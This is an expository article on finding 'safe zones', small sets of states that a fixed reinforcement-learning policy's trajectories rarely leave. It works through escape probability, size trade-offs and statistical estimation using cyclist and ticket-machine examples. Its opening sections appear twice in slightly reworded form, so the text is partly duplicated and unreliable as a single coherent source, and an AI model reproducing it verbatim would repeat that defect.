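# Finding a small set of states that a reinforcement learning agent's trajectories rarely leave

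## What a safe zone is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Once the agent has settled on a way of acting, it may encounter only a small part of that environment, just as a commuter with hundreds of possible streets to take might use only twenty. A safe zone is a small set of situations that contains most of the agent's runs from beginning to end. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) posed the problem of finding such a set in *Finding Safe Zones of policies Markov Decision Processes*, which also gives the definitions that follow. "Safe" here means only that the agent rarely leaves the set, so the situations inside may still be dangerous.

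### States, policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S (the situations the agent can be in), a start state s₀, a set of actions, and a transition function P′, where P′(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

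Suppose a cyclist rides through a town to the office every morning. The states are seven places: home, a bridge, a market, a park, a square, a canal path and the office. At home she has two actions, to head for the bridge or to head for the park, and under her policy she chooses the bridge nine times in ten. The environment is also random, because roadworks divert her to the market one time in ten when she heads for the bridge. The bridge and the market both lead to the square, the park leads to the canal path, and the square and the canal path both lead to the office.

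Once the policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the description. All that matters is how likely each place is to follow each other place, and that comes from averaging over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P′(s, a, s′)

The cyclist goes from home to the bridge with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, to the market with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and to the park with probability 0.10. This process is a Markov chain, which means that its next state depends only on the current one. Running any policy in a decision process produces a Markov chain. Cohen and colleagues note that any Markov chain can arise this way, so their guarantees also cover random processes without decisions.

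A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run, (s₀, s₁, …, s_H), where the number of steps, H, is called the horizon. For the cyclist, H is 3 and only three trajectories are possible: by the bridge and the square (probability 0.81), by the market and the square (0.09), or by the park and the canal path (0.10). In a larger town, some rides would take fewer steps than others, so a rider who arrives early stays at the office until step H.

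### Escape probability and the smallest safe set

Take any set of states F. A trajectory escapes F if at least one of its states lies outside F. The escape probability Δ(F) is the probability that a random trajectory does so:

Δ(F) = Pr[τ ⊄ F], where τ is a random trajectory treated as a set of states

The coverage of F, 1 − Δ(F), is the share of trajectories that stay entirely inside F. A set is ρ-safe if its escape probability is at most ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. A (ρ, k) safe zone is a ρ-safe set with at most k states, and k*(ρ) is the size of the smallest ρ-safe set. For the cyclist, a few sets compare as follows.

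| Places in the set | Size | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Home, bridge, square, office | 4 | 0.19 |
| The same four and the park | 5 | 0.19 |
| The same four and the market | 5 | 0.10 |
| The same four, the park and the canal path | 6 | 0.09 |
| Everything except the bridge | 6 | 0.81 |
| All seven | 7 | 0 |

The first and last rows are the trivial answers. Every trajectory escapes the empty set, and none can escape the set of all states. Neither set is useful, and the problem is to find a good one in between. With ρ = 0.2, the smallest safe zone in the cyclist's town has four places, so k*(0.2) = 4. Every ride passes through four places, so a smaller set cannot contain a complete ride. With ρ = 0.1, the smallest safe zone has five places. Several safe zones may be equally good. For ρ = 0.1 and k = 6, the set in the sixth row of the table fails, but the set in the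 fifth row qualifies, and so does the five-place set that includes the market with any sixth place added.

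## What a safe zone is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Once the agent has settled on a way of acting, it may encounter only a small part of that environment. A safe zone is a small set of situations that contains most of the agent's runs from beginning to end. Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) posed the problem of finding such a set in *Finding Safe Zones of policies Markov Decision Processes*, which also supplies the definitions that follow. "Safe" here means only that the agent rarely leaves the set, and the situations inside may still be dangerous.

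### States, policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S (the situations the agent can be in), a start state s₀, a set of actions, and a transition function P′, where P′(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

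Suppose a cyclist rides to the office every morning through a town with seven places, which are the states: home, a bridge, a market, a park, a square, a canal path and the office. At home she has two actions, heading for the bridge or heading for the park, and her policy is to choose the bridge nine times in ten. The environment is also random, because when she heads for the bridge, roadworks divert her to the market one time in ten. The bridge and the market both lead to the square, the park leads to the canal path, and the square and the canal path both lead to the office.

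With a fixed policy, the actions drop out of the description. All that matters is how likely each place is to follow each other place, and that comes from averaging over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P′(s, a, s′)

The cyclist goes from home to the bridge with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, to the market with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and to the park with probability 0.10. A process like this, whose next state depends only on the current one, is a Markov chain. Every policy induces a Markov chain on its decision process. Cohen and colleagues note that any Markov chain can arise this way, so their guarantees also cover random processes that involve no choices.

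A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run, (s₀, s₁, …, s_H), and the horizon, H, is the number of steps. For the cyclist, H is 3, and only three trajectories are possible: via the bridge and the square (probability 0.81), via the market and the square (0.09), or via the park and the canal path (0.10). In a larger town, where some rides would take fewer steps than others, the model can let a rider who arrives early stay at the office until step H.

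### Escape probability and the smallest safe set

Take any set of states F. A trajectory escapes F if at least one of its states lies outside F. The escape probability Δ(F) is the probability that a random trajectory does so:

Δ(F) = Pr[τ ⊄ F], where τ is a random trajectory treated as a set of states

The coverage of F is 1 − Δ(F), the share of trajectories that stay entirely inside F. A set is ρ-safe if its escape probability, Δ(F), is at most ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. A (ρ, k) safe zone is a ρ-safe set with at most k states, and k*(ρ) is the size of the smallest ρ-safe set. Some possible sets in the cyclist's town compare as follows.

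| Places in the set | Size | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Home, bridge, square, office | 4 | 0.19 |
| The same four and the park | 5 | 0.19 |
| The same four and the market | 5 | 0.10 |
| The same four, the park and the canal path | 6 | 0.09 |
| Everything except the bridge | 6 | 0.81 |
| All seven | 7 | 0 |

The empty set and the set of all states are trivial answers. Every trajectory escapes the empty set, and the set of all states is too large to be useful, although no trajectory can escape it. The problem is to find a small set that trajectories rarely escape. With ρ = 0.2, the smallest safe zone has four places, because every ride passes through four and a smaller set cannot hold a complete ride. So k*(0.2) = 4, and a similar check gives k*(0.1) = 5. Safe zones need not be unique. For ρ = 0.1 and k = 6, the set with the park and the canal path qualifies, and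 so does the five-place set with the market, with or without a sixth place.

A trajectory counts as an escape if any of its states lies outside the set. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an easier problem, choosing a set that minimizes the average number of visited states outside it. Keeping the most visited states solves the easier problem. In the town, that would mean adding the park as the fifth place, since the cyclist passes the park on 10% of rides and the market on only 9%. But adding the park alone does not reduce escapes, because every ride through it continues along the canal path, which is outside the set. Adding the market instead completes a whole route and lowers the escape probability from 0.19 to 0.10. Cohen and colleagues count whole trajectories because a cycle lane that stops halfway does not give the rider a safe journey.

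A safe zone depends on the policy as well as on the town. If the same cyclist started choosing the park nine times in ten, her rides would escape the old four-place set with probability 0.91, and the new four-place zone would be home, park, canal path and office. A small zone also doesn't show that the policy is good. Cohen and colleagues ran two policies on a grid of 900 squares with the same start and goal, where a random drift sometimes pushed the agent downwards. One policy went right, then up to the goal, and the other went to the middle row, then right. The second needed fewer squares for the same coverage, although it took longer to reach the goal.

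### What the learner knows

In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the learner is the algorithm that has to find the set. It takes as input the states, the start state, the horizon and a target ρ chosen by the user. It has no access to the transition probabilities, the policy, or k*(ρ). Its only other source of information is random trajectories from the induced Markov chain.

A town planner with a map and a log of anonymous rides is in about this position. She can see where riders went, but not what they were trying to do or how often roadworks forced them to go another way. She also cannot ask a rider to try another street to find out what happens. If a route is not in her log, she cannot tell whether riders never use it or only use it rarely.

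She can estimate a proposed set's escape probability by checking what share of fresh rides leaves it, but because she doesn't know k*(ρ), she has no equally simple way to check whether the set is as small as possible. A set of forty junctions may be that small or twice as large as necessary, and the rides that stay inside it look the same in either case. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard even for someone who knows every transition probability, so the proposed algorithm aims for a set that may be somewhat larger than the optimum and have a somewhat higher escape probability.

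### Rarely left and harmless

The definition of Δ(F) does not involve harm, so a set with a low escape probability can contain a hazard, and a harmless state can lie outside every small safe zone.

Suppose that lorries turn across the cycle lane at the bridge and the cyclist cannot see them coming. She crosses the bridge on 81% of her rides, so any set without it has an escape probability of at least 0.81. Every 0.2-safe set must therefore include the bridge. More generally, let p(s) be the visit probability of a state s, the probability that a random trajectory passes through s at least once. If p(s) is greater than ρ, then s belongs to every ρ-safe set, however dangerous it is.

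The market is the opposite case. Suppose it is a quiet side street where no cyclist has ever been hurt. At ρ = 0.2 the smallest safe zone still leaves it out, so each of the 9% of rides that pass through it counts as an escape, even though the cyclist reaches the office unhurt.

A harmless set is a set of states that meet a stated safety requirement, whether or not trajectories stay in it. This is what most people would expect "safe" to mean. Someone has to state the requirement and check the states against it, and samples that record only where the agent went can't replace either step, however many there are. Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from a requirement and looks for the best policy that satisfies it, either by writing safety into the objective or by restricting how the agent explores. Cohen and colleagues distinguish their problem from that work because they take the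 policy as given and look for a zone that no specific safety requirement characterises.

A ρ-safe set can contain harmful states, so inspectors need to check each one. If they find every state harmless, at least a fraction 1 − ρ of trajectories pass only through harmless states. The rest may enter states that nobody has checked. Checking the whole set is practical because it is small.

### Origin and uses

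*Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019), a paper on verifying probabilistic systems, had already defined a similar set, which a system leaves with probability below ε whatever policy it follows. The safe-zone problem considers a single fixed policy and dates from a preprint that Cohen and colleagues posted on 23 February 2022 and revised in October 2023.

In between, the work appeared at two workshops at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. One was on machine learning for autonomous driving, and the other, held on 9 December, was on *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Moshkovitz, Cohen and Mansour, 2022), written for the second workshop, made a stronger claim about safety. It presented the zone as a method for improving safety and proposed that a trajectory not entirely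 inside it is "potentially unsafe and should be examined". That is sensible advice where the usual course of events has a good record, as on a production line whose ordinary output has passed inspection for months. On the cyclist's route, it would mean examining the market on 9% of mornings and never examining the bridge. The main conference paper of the following year, also titled *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2023), begins its abstract by defining the zone plainly as a subset of states that holds most of the policy's trajectories.

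One example from the paper is a production line where a robotic arm assembles products, and an unusual sequence of states during assembly may mean a faulty product. An alarm that calls the operator whenever the arm leaves a ρ-safe set will sound for at most a fraction ρ of products, which limits how often the operator is interrupted. If the set is also small, the manufacturer can test each state in it and so vouch for most of the output with a much smaller testing budget.

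Safe zones also have uses in transport. Cohen and colleagues (2022) propose paving cycle lanes along a safe zone of existing commutes, so that as many riders as possible have a lane from door to door. They also consider roadside sensors for driverless cars. Equipping a whole city would be expensive, but a small zone could contain most commutes from start to finish, and they suggest that it would also fit regulations that allow driverless operation only within a limited area. In both cases, someone has to make the zone harmless after finding it, by building the lanes or installing the sensors.

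A reduced edition of a piece of software is similar. The states are what the program can be doing, and the reduced edition keeps only those that most sessions need. Cohen and colleagues describe the equivalent for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy observed behaviour. Their compact policy has instructions only for the states in the zone. They assign zero reward to any run that reaches a state without instructions, and the escape probability is the share of runs that do so.

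The last use of a safe zone is to explain a trained policy. Researchers often have only a very large table or a neural network to look at, and a safe zone gives them a short list of the states where the policy spends most of its runs. Cohen and colleagues class this as a summary made after the fact, and they imagine a town council using one to explain to residents why the cycle lanes run where they do. A safe zone can serve this purpose even if it includes a dangerous state on the policy's usual route, because the bridge is on the list and a resident who knows about the lorries can point it out.

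## The trade-off between size and escape probability

Adding states to a set can never make more trajectories escape it, but how much each extra state helps is harder to predict. A process with six states shows why.

### A machine with six screens

Suppose a ticket machine has six screens, and every sale starts at screen s₀. With probability 0.4 the customer asks for a single ticket (screen a) and then pays for it (screen a′). With probability 0.6 she asks for a season ticket (screen b) and then picks a monthly one (b₁) or an annual one (b₂), each half the time. The horizon is H = 2, and there are three possible trajectories:

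- s₀, a, a′, with probability 0.4
- s₀, b, b₁, with probability 0.3
- s₀, b, b₂, with probability 0.3

The manufacturer wants to sell a cheaper model with fewer screens. A sale goes through only if the cheaper model has every screen the sale needs. The best choice for each number of screens is as follows.

| Screens | Best set | Coverage | Escape probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Any | 0 | 1 |
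| 3 | s₀, a, a′ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | s₀, b, b₁, b₂ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | s₀, a, a′, b and either b₁ or b₂ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | All | 1 | 0 |

A set of four screens can hold s₀ and three others. Both season-ticket routes fit together because they share screen b. The single-ticket route takes up two of the three places, which leaves too few for a season-ticket route.

To find k*(ρ), go down the table to the first row with an escape probability of at most ρ:

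- k*(ρ) = 6 if 0 ≤ ρ < 0.3
- k*(ρ) = 5 if 0.3 ≤ ρ < 0.4
- k*(ρ) = 4 if 0.4 ≤ ρ < 0.6
- k*(ρ) = 3 if 0.6 ≤ ρ < 1

When the allowed escape probability ρ is 1, even the empty set qualifies. As ρ decreases, the minimum set size increases in steps, because the number of states is finite. Lowering ρ from 0.59 to 0.40 leaves the minimum size unchanged, while lowering it from 0.30 to 0.29 adds one screen.

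The gains also don't shrink steadily. The third screen adds 0.4 to the coverage, the fourth 0.2, the fifth 0.1 and the sixth 0.3. A manufacturer who stopped at five because the gains were shrinking would miss the second-largest gain in the table.

Graph theorists study both ways of reading such a table. They would treat each trajectory as a hyperedge, which is a group of points. *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (2016) covers the task of choosing k points that contain as many whole groups as possible, which is the task of a manufacturer with room for four screens. It also defines Minimum p-Union, the task of choosing p groups that together use as few points as possible. A manufacturer who has promised that 60% of sales will go through faces a version of Minimum p-Union in which some groups count for more than others.

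### The best sets are not nested

The best three-screen set and the best four-screen set share only s₀. If the manufacturer builds the three-screen model and later adds any fourth screen, coverage stays at 0.4. To reach 0.6 with four screens, she has to replace a and a′ with three other screens. The best five-screen set has a and a′ again, but one fewer season-ticket screen.

Removing screens one at a time can also fail to find the smallest set. Suppose ρ = 0.4 and the manufacturer has the five-screen set s₀, a, a′, b, b₁. Its escape probability is 0.3, and removing any one screen raises that to at least 0.6, so she might conclude that the set is as small as it can be, even though the best four-screen set also meets the target. The five-screen set is minimal in Křetínský and Meggendorfer's sense, which means that no smaller core lies inside it.

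Single observations are easier to deal with than trajectories. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) is about finding the smallest region that contains a given share of random points. Under certain assumptions, that region is the set where the probability density exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold enlarges the region to cover more points, without removing anything from it.

With trajectories, the value of a state depends on which other states are in the set. Screen b₂ adds nothing to a machine that has only s₀, but adds 0.3 to a machine that has s₀ and b. Adding a state s to a set F raises the coverage by the probability that a trajectory passes through s and otherwise stays in F. As F grows, more trajectories can meet this condition, so the gain from adding s never shrinks. A function with this property is called supermodular. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Supermodular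 Maximization with Cardinality Constraints*, contrast such functions with additive ones, in which each element has a fixed value, so the best k elements are the k most valuable. They note that for supermodular functions, repeatedly adding the best single element can give a result arbitrarily far from the optimum, even with only four elements to choose from.

### Counting missing states is an easier problem

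Minimising the average number of visited states outside the set is easier, as mentioned earlier, because that quantity is additive:

E[number of visited states outside F] = Σ p(s), summed over the states s outside F

Each state s outside F counts as one missing state with probability p(s), and expected values add even when visits to different states are dependent. Leaving s out of F therefore always adds p(s) to the expected number of missing states, whatever else F contains, which is why keeping the most visited states works. On the ticket machine, p(s) is 1 for s₀, 0.6 for b, 0.4 for a and a′, and 0.3 for b₁ and b₂.

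The three most visited screens are s₀, b and either a or a′, and no sale can go through on those three alone. The four most visited are s₀, b, a and a′, which cover 0.4 of sales, while s₀, b, b₁ and b₂ would cover 0.6. The additive measure still favors the four most visited screens because it counts the average number of missing screens per sale, even though one missing screen is enough to lose a sale. That average is 0.6 for the most visited four, where 60% of sales each lack one screen, and 0.8 for the other set, where 40% of sales each lack two.

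Cohen and colleagues warn that if the designers of a reduced edition of a piece of software kept only the 90% most popular states, they might leave out the state that lets users save their work.

The two measures are related. If F contains s₀, every trajectory that escapes visits at least one state outside F and at most H of them, so

Δ(F) ≤ E[number of visited states outside F] ≤ H · Δ(F)

The two four-screen sets are at opposite ends of this range, since 0.6 = 1 × 0.6 and 0.8 = 2 × 0.4. The range is narrow when H = 2, but when H = 300, a set that misses an average of three states per trajectory could have an escape probability anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

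### Choosing the state description

The number of states needed depends on what counts as a state, so this has to be decided before searching for a small set. Suppose the ticket machine's manufacturer treats the monthly and annual screens as one state, "choose a season ticket". Three states are then enough to cover 0.6 of sales instead of four, even though the machine hasn't changed.

Merging states can never increase k*(ρ). Replacing each state in the smallest ρ-safe set with the merged state that contains it gives a set with no more states than the old one, and every trajectory that stayed inside the old set stays inside the new one. Merging all states into one gives a safe zone of size 1 with an escape probability of 0, but this provides no information about the agent's behavior. The size of a safe zone therefore means little without knowing how the states are defined, and comparing two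 sizes is fair only if both use the same definition.

Merging also hides differences that may matter. Suppose a fault on the annual screen charges customers twice. Anyone who inspects the safe zone state by state will look at b₂ if it is a separate state. But if b₂ is merged with b₁, an inspector might try only the monthly option, find nothing wrong and approve both. A merged state belongs in a harmless set only if everything inside it is harmless. The manufacturer also can no longer keep the monthly screen and drop the annual one.

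Merging states can also mean that the process is no longer a Markov chain. If two merged states lead to different states, the next state may depend on how the trajectory reached the merged state. An escape probability calculated from the merged transition probabilities can then be wrong, although counting escapes in a log of real trajectories still gives a sound estimate.

Splitting states makes the set larger, as when the step number is added to the description. A cyclist who reaches the office early and waits there occupies one state in the ordinary description, but a new state at every step if the description includes the time. Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that for a horizon of n steps, the naive version of this approach stores |S| · n values instead of |S|. The extra states are worthwhile if time makes a practical difference, for example if the bridge is dangerous only at rush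 hour. A sensible rule is to merge two situations only if the user would inspect or equip them together anyway.

### Choosing the horizon

If the manufacturer looked only at the first step of each sale (H = 1), two screens, s₀ and b, would cover 60% of sales, but at H = 2 they cover none. A trajectory that has left a set by step 1 has also left it by step 2, so a longer horizon cannot lower the set's escape probability or k*(ρ).

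Křetínský and Meggendorfer measured this on a model of the cell cycle with 431,101 states. The model involves no choices, so a core is a set with a low escape probability. With that probability kept below 0.001, their algorithm found cores of 3,006 states for 50 steps, 3,590 for 100 steps and 7,769 for 200 steps. Smaller cores may exist, because the algorithm doesn't guarantee the smallest.

A simple formula shows how quickly small risks build up. Suppose that at every step, a trajectory still inside the set has the same probability q of leaving it. It stays inside for one step with probability 1 − q and for H steps with probability (1 − q)^H, so

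Δ(F) = 1 − (1 − q)^H

| Leak per step, q | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 300 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |

When the escape probability is small, it is roughly q · H, the leak per step times the number of steps. Keeping it to at most 5% over 300 steps requires a leak of at most about 0.00017 per step, or one escape in roughly 5,800 steps.

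*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to AI agents that fail partway through long tasks. Ord notes that under a constant leak, it makes no difference whether an hour's work is counted as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. For a safe zone, this means one should first choose a real length of time, such as one commute or one sale, and then set H to the number of steps the model divides it into.

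Real leaks are often not constant. Ord's constant-rate model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. Later analyses concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, but only under assumptions about how the runs and tasks are related.

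A log may combine trajectories from several agents with different leaks. Suppose half the trajectories leak at 0.01 per step and half at 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, 55% of them escape, but putting the average leak, 0.00505, into the formula gives 99%. The formula overestimates escape because the leakiest trajectories tend to escape early, leaving mostly those with the lower leak. For any such mixture, the escape probability calculated from the average leak is never too low.

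A user with a log of complete trajectories doesn't need the formula. The log shows when each trajectory first left the set, which is enough to estimate the escape probability at every horizon up to the length of the trajectories. Křetínský and Meggendorfer recommend looking at the escape probability as a function of the horizon, because a single value can hide a sudden change. The section "What happens when the policy can change" also discusses how the escape probability grows past the chosen horizon.

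### Choosing ρ

In some applications the user doesn't choose ρ directly. If a city can afford a fixed number of roadside sensors, that number sets k, and ρ is the lowest escape probability that any set of k states achieves. On a production line, how often the operator can respond to an alarm sets ρ, which then determines the size of the set. In both cases, ρ measures how often escapes happen, not how bad they would be.

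Minimizing a combined cost avoids having to fix the set's size or escape probability in advance, but it can exclude intermediate sizes. Suppose each screen costs the manufacturer 1 unit and losing every sale would cost D units, so that a set F costs |F| + D · Δ(F) in total. The cheapest option is no screens if D is below 6 and all six if D is above 6. No value of D makes three, four or five screens the best choice. At D = 6, for example, four screens cost 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 units, while either extreme costs 6.

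This is common with supermodular functions. The sets that a fixed penalty per state can select are nested, unlike the best sets of each size, and they come from what *Convergence to Lexicographically Optimal Base in a (Contra)Polymatroid* (2023) calls a dense decomposition. The decomposition starts with the largest set that has the highest value per element, then takes the group of remaining elements that adds the most value per element, and so on. On the ticket machine, the first set contains all six screens, because they cover 0.167 of sales per screen and the best four cover only 0.15. Chen and colleagues note that supermodular problems without a size limit have efficient solutions, so using a penalty instead of a size limit makes the computation easier, but it can skip every size the user was considering.

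Fixing ρ without seeing the rest of the curve also has drawbacks. A manufacturer who picked ρ = 0.25 because it sounded reasonable would pay for all six screens, but she might have preferred five if she had known that they lose 30% of sales. If she picked ρ = 0.5, she would need four screens, but the best four have an escape probability of 0.4, so a report that gave only the target would understate how well they perform. In larger models too, a much stricter limit can require relatively few extra states. In the cell-cycle model, tightening the limit from 0.001 to 0.000001 over 100 steps increased the set from 3,590 states to 11,465, about three times as many for a limit a thousand times stricter. Both sets are a small fraction of the model's 431,101 states.

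Finding the best set of each size is usually too hard, so the exact curve is unknown, but it can be bounded. The size of any ρ-safe set that an algorithm finds is an upper limit on k*(ρ). On Cohen and colleagues' grid of 900 squares with H = 300, for example, 250 squares covered more than 80% of test trajectories under one policy, and about 126 squares covered more than 85% under the other. Every ρ-safe set must contain every state with p(s) > ρ, so the number of such states is a lower limit. On the ticket machine, this lower limit is exact at ρ = 0.25, where all six screens qualify, but at ρ = 0.4 it is two, half the true value of four. If the two limits are close at a given ρ, further search can shrink the set only slightly.

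## Measuring the escape probability of a given set

A user who knows the transition probabilities can calculate Δ(F) exactly. Otherwise, she has to estimate it from trajectories, and the estimate is reliable only if she picked F before seeing those trajectories.

### Exact calculation when the chain is known

Cohen and colleagues replace everything outside F with one extra state, called the sink. Any transition from F to a state outside F now leads to the sink, and a trajectory that enters the sink stays there. If s₀ is in F, the new transition probabilities are:

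- P_F(s, s′) = P(s, s′) for s and s′ both in F
- P_F(s, sink) = Σ P(s, s′), summed over the states s′ outside F
- P_F(sink, sink) = 1

The sink has no way out because a trajectory that leaves F at step 5 and returns at step 6 still counts as an escape. The escape probability is then the probability of being in the sink at the last step:

Δ(F) = Pr[s_H = sink]

The calculation starts with all the probability on s₀ and moves it along the transitions one step at a time. In the ticket machine with the set {s₀, a, a′, b, b₁}, only the transition from b to b₂ leaves the set, so it is the only one to redirect.

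| Step | s₀ | a | b | a′ | b₁ | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The escape probability at H = 2 is therefore 0.3. The last column also gives the escape probability for every shorter horizon.

Each step handles at most |S|² transitions, so the calculation takes O(H|S|²) time. For Cohen and colleagues' grid of 900 squares and 300 steps, that is up to 243 million multiplications. But under a fixed policy, the agent can reach at most two squares in one step, by making its intended move or by drifting down, so a program that skips impossible transitions needs only about 540,000 multiplications.

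Probabilistic model checking, the field that verifies properties of random systems, has long dealt with the same problem. Its usual question is how likely a system is to reach a target state within a number of steps, and here the targets are the states outside F. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021) describes the same trick of giving target states no way out. One can also work backwards, with a recursion that *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) sets out. Let uₙ(s) be the probability of leaving F within n steps when starting from s. It is 1 for any s outside F, u₀(s) is 0 for any s inside F, and otherwise

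uₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · uₙ₋₁(s′), summed over all states s′

On the ticket machine, u₁(a) = 0 and u₁(b) = 0.5, so u₂(s₀) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as before. The backward method gives the escape probability from every state in F, as well as from the start, so a manufacturer can see that half of the customers who reach screen b will need the missing screen.

A short program can describe a chain with more states than a computer can store. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling trajectories is often faster in that case, even though the chain is known.

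### Estimating from a sample

To estimate the escape probability of a set F, we run N trajectories and count the number X that leave F. The estimate is Δ̂(F) = X/N. This is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, so the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states or the horizon, although longer trajectories take more time to run.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. For independent trajectories and a set F chosen in advance,

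Pr[ |Δ̂(F) − Δ(F)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to λ, the chance of error the user will accept, and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/λ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence (λ = 0.05), N is 18,445. Halving ε makes N four times as large, but reducing λ to 0.005, for 99.5% confidence, raises N only to 29,958.

The trajectories must be independent. If a planner's 18,445 rides come from 50 commuters who each repeat a favourite route, her estimate depends mostly on which 50 people are in the log.

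Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it doesn't use the fact that the count X has a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval does use this fact, and can be narrower as a result. Its upper end is the value of Δ(F) at which seeing X or fewer escapes would have probability λ/2. Its lower end is the value at which seeing X or more would have probability λ/2. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend this interval in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*. They calculate that it needs at most 9,701 trajectories for the same ε and λ, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality. It needs the most when the escape probability is near one half, and fewer when the probability is small.

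The formula in many textbooks, Δ̂ ± 1.96 · √(Δ̂(1 − Δ̂)/N), is less reliable. If no trajectory escapes, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that escape is impossible. If the true escape probability is 0.001 and a user runs 1,000 trajectories, she has a 37% chance of seeing no escapes, in which case her "95%" interval excludes the true value. Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model-checking tools and found that, of the eight that estimate probabilities from a fixed sample, only five used a default method that achieves its stated confidence level.

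### A cheaper test for small escape probabilities

An error of 0.01 in the estimated escape probability is acceptable when ρ = 0.2 but too large when ρ = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.84 million trajectories for an error of ε = 0.001. If the user only wants to know whether F is ρ-safe, she can run far fewer trajectories and check that none escapes F.

If Δ(F) were greater than ρ, the chance of seeing no escapes in N trajectories would be less than (1 − ρ)^N. Requiring this to be at most λ gives

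N ≥ ln(λ) / ln(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.001 and λ = 0.05, that is 2,995 trajectories. A rough version, easy to remember, is 3/ρ.

The test needs relatively few trajectories, but a good set can fail it. A set with an escape probability of 0.0005, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. Even at 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, it passes only 74% of the time. A user who expects occasional escapes can plan a larger test. For example, allowing at most one escape in 4,742 trajectories gives the same 95% confidence.

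She has to choose between these tests before she starts. Suppose she runs 2,995 trajectories, sees one escape, and continues to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of passing a set whose escape probability is exactly 0.001. Using both tests this way raises that chance to about 7.6%.

Checking after every trajectory and stopping when the interval looks good has the same flaw. Kueffner and colleagues show that for common kinds of interval, some such stopping rules return an interval that misses the true value with probability one. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated confidence, so the user can stop at any time. A simpler solution is to fix N in advance.

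### Choosing and testing on the same trajectories

The most common error is to use the same trajectories to find a set and to measure its escape probability. Suppose every ride in a town starts at the station and ends in one of 10,000 side streets, all equally likely. A planner records 100 rides and proposes the set of all the places they visited. None of these rides leaves the set, so she estimates an escape probability of 0, and the test for zero escapes in 100 rides would put the true value below about 3% with 95% confidence. But the set contains at most 100 of the side streets, so each future ride has at least a 99% chance of leaving it.

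The formulas above apply only to a set chosen without looking at the sample. The planner's set fits her sample because she built it from that sample.

A smaller bias remains when someone compares many candidate sets and keeps the one with the lowest estimated escape probability. Suppose 1,000 sets each have an escape probability of 0.10, and each is tested on its own 300 trajectories. The lowest estimate will be about 0.05 by chance. If the candidates share one sample, their estimates are correlated and the bias is usually smaller, but the lowest estimate is still too low on average.

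A fresh test sample removes the bias. The user searches with one batch of trajectories, fixes the set, and measures it with another batch not used in the search. Cohen and colleagues estimated coverage on their grid from a separate test set of 2,000 trajectories. With that many trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. At 80% coverage, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives a tighter margin of about 1.8 points.

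That margin is for a single set. Reporting on m sets from the same test sample requires replacing λ with λ/m, so that the chances of error still add up to at most λ. For 100 sets and 2,000 trajectories, the margin grows from 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points. If the user alters a set because of its test result, the test sample becomes part of the search and she needs another one. The safe-zone algorithm described later tests its set repeatedly as the set grows, so it has to account for the repeated tests.

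Someone who can't set trajectories aside can instead ask for a sample so large that the estimate is accurate for every possible set of the chosen size. It then makes no difference how she found hers. There are at most |S|^k sets with k states, so she gives each of them an error allowance of λ/|S|^k. Putting that into the Hoeffding formula gives

N ≥ (k · ln|S| + ln(2/λ)) / (2ε²)

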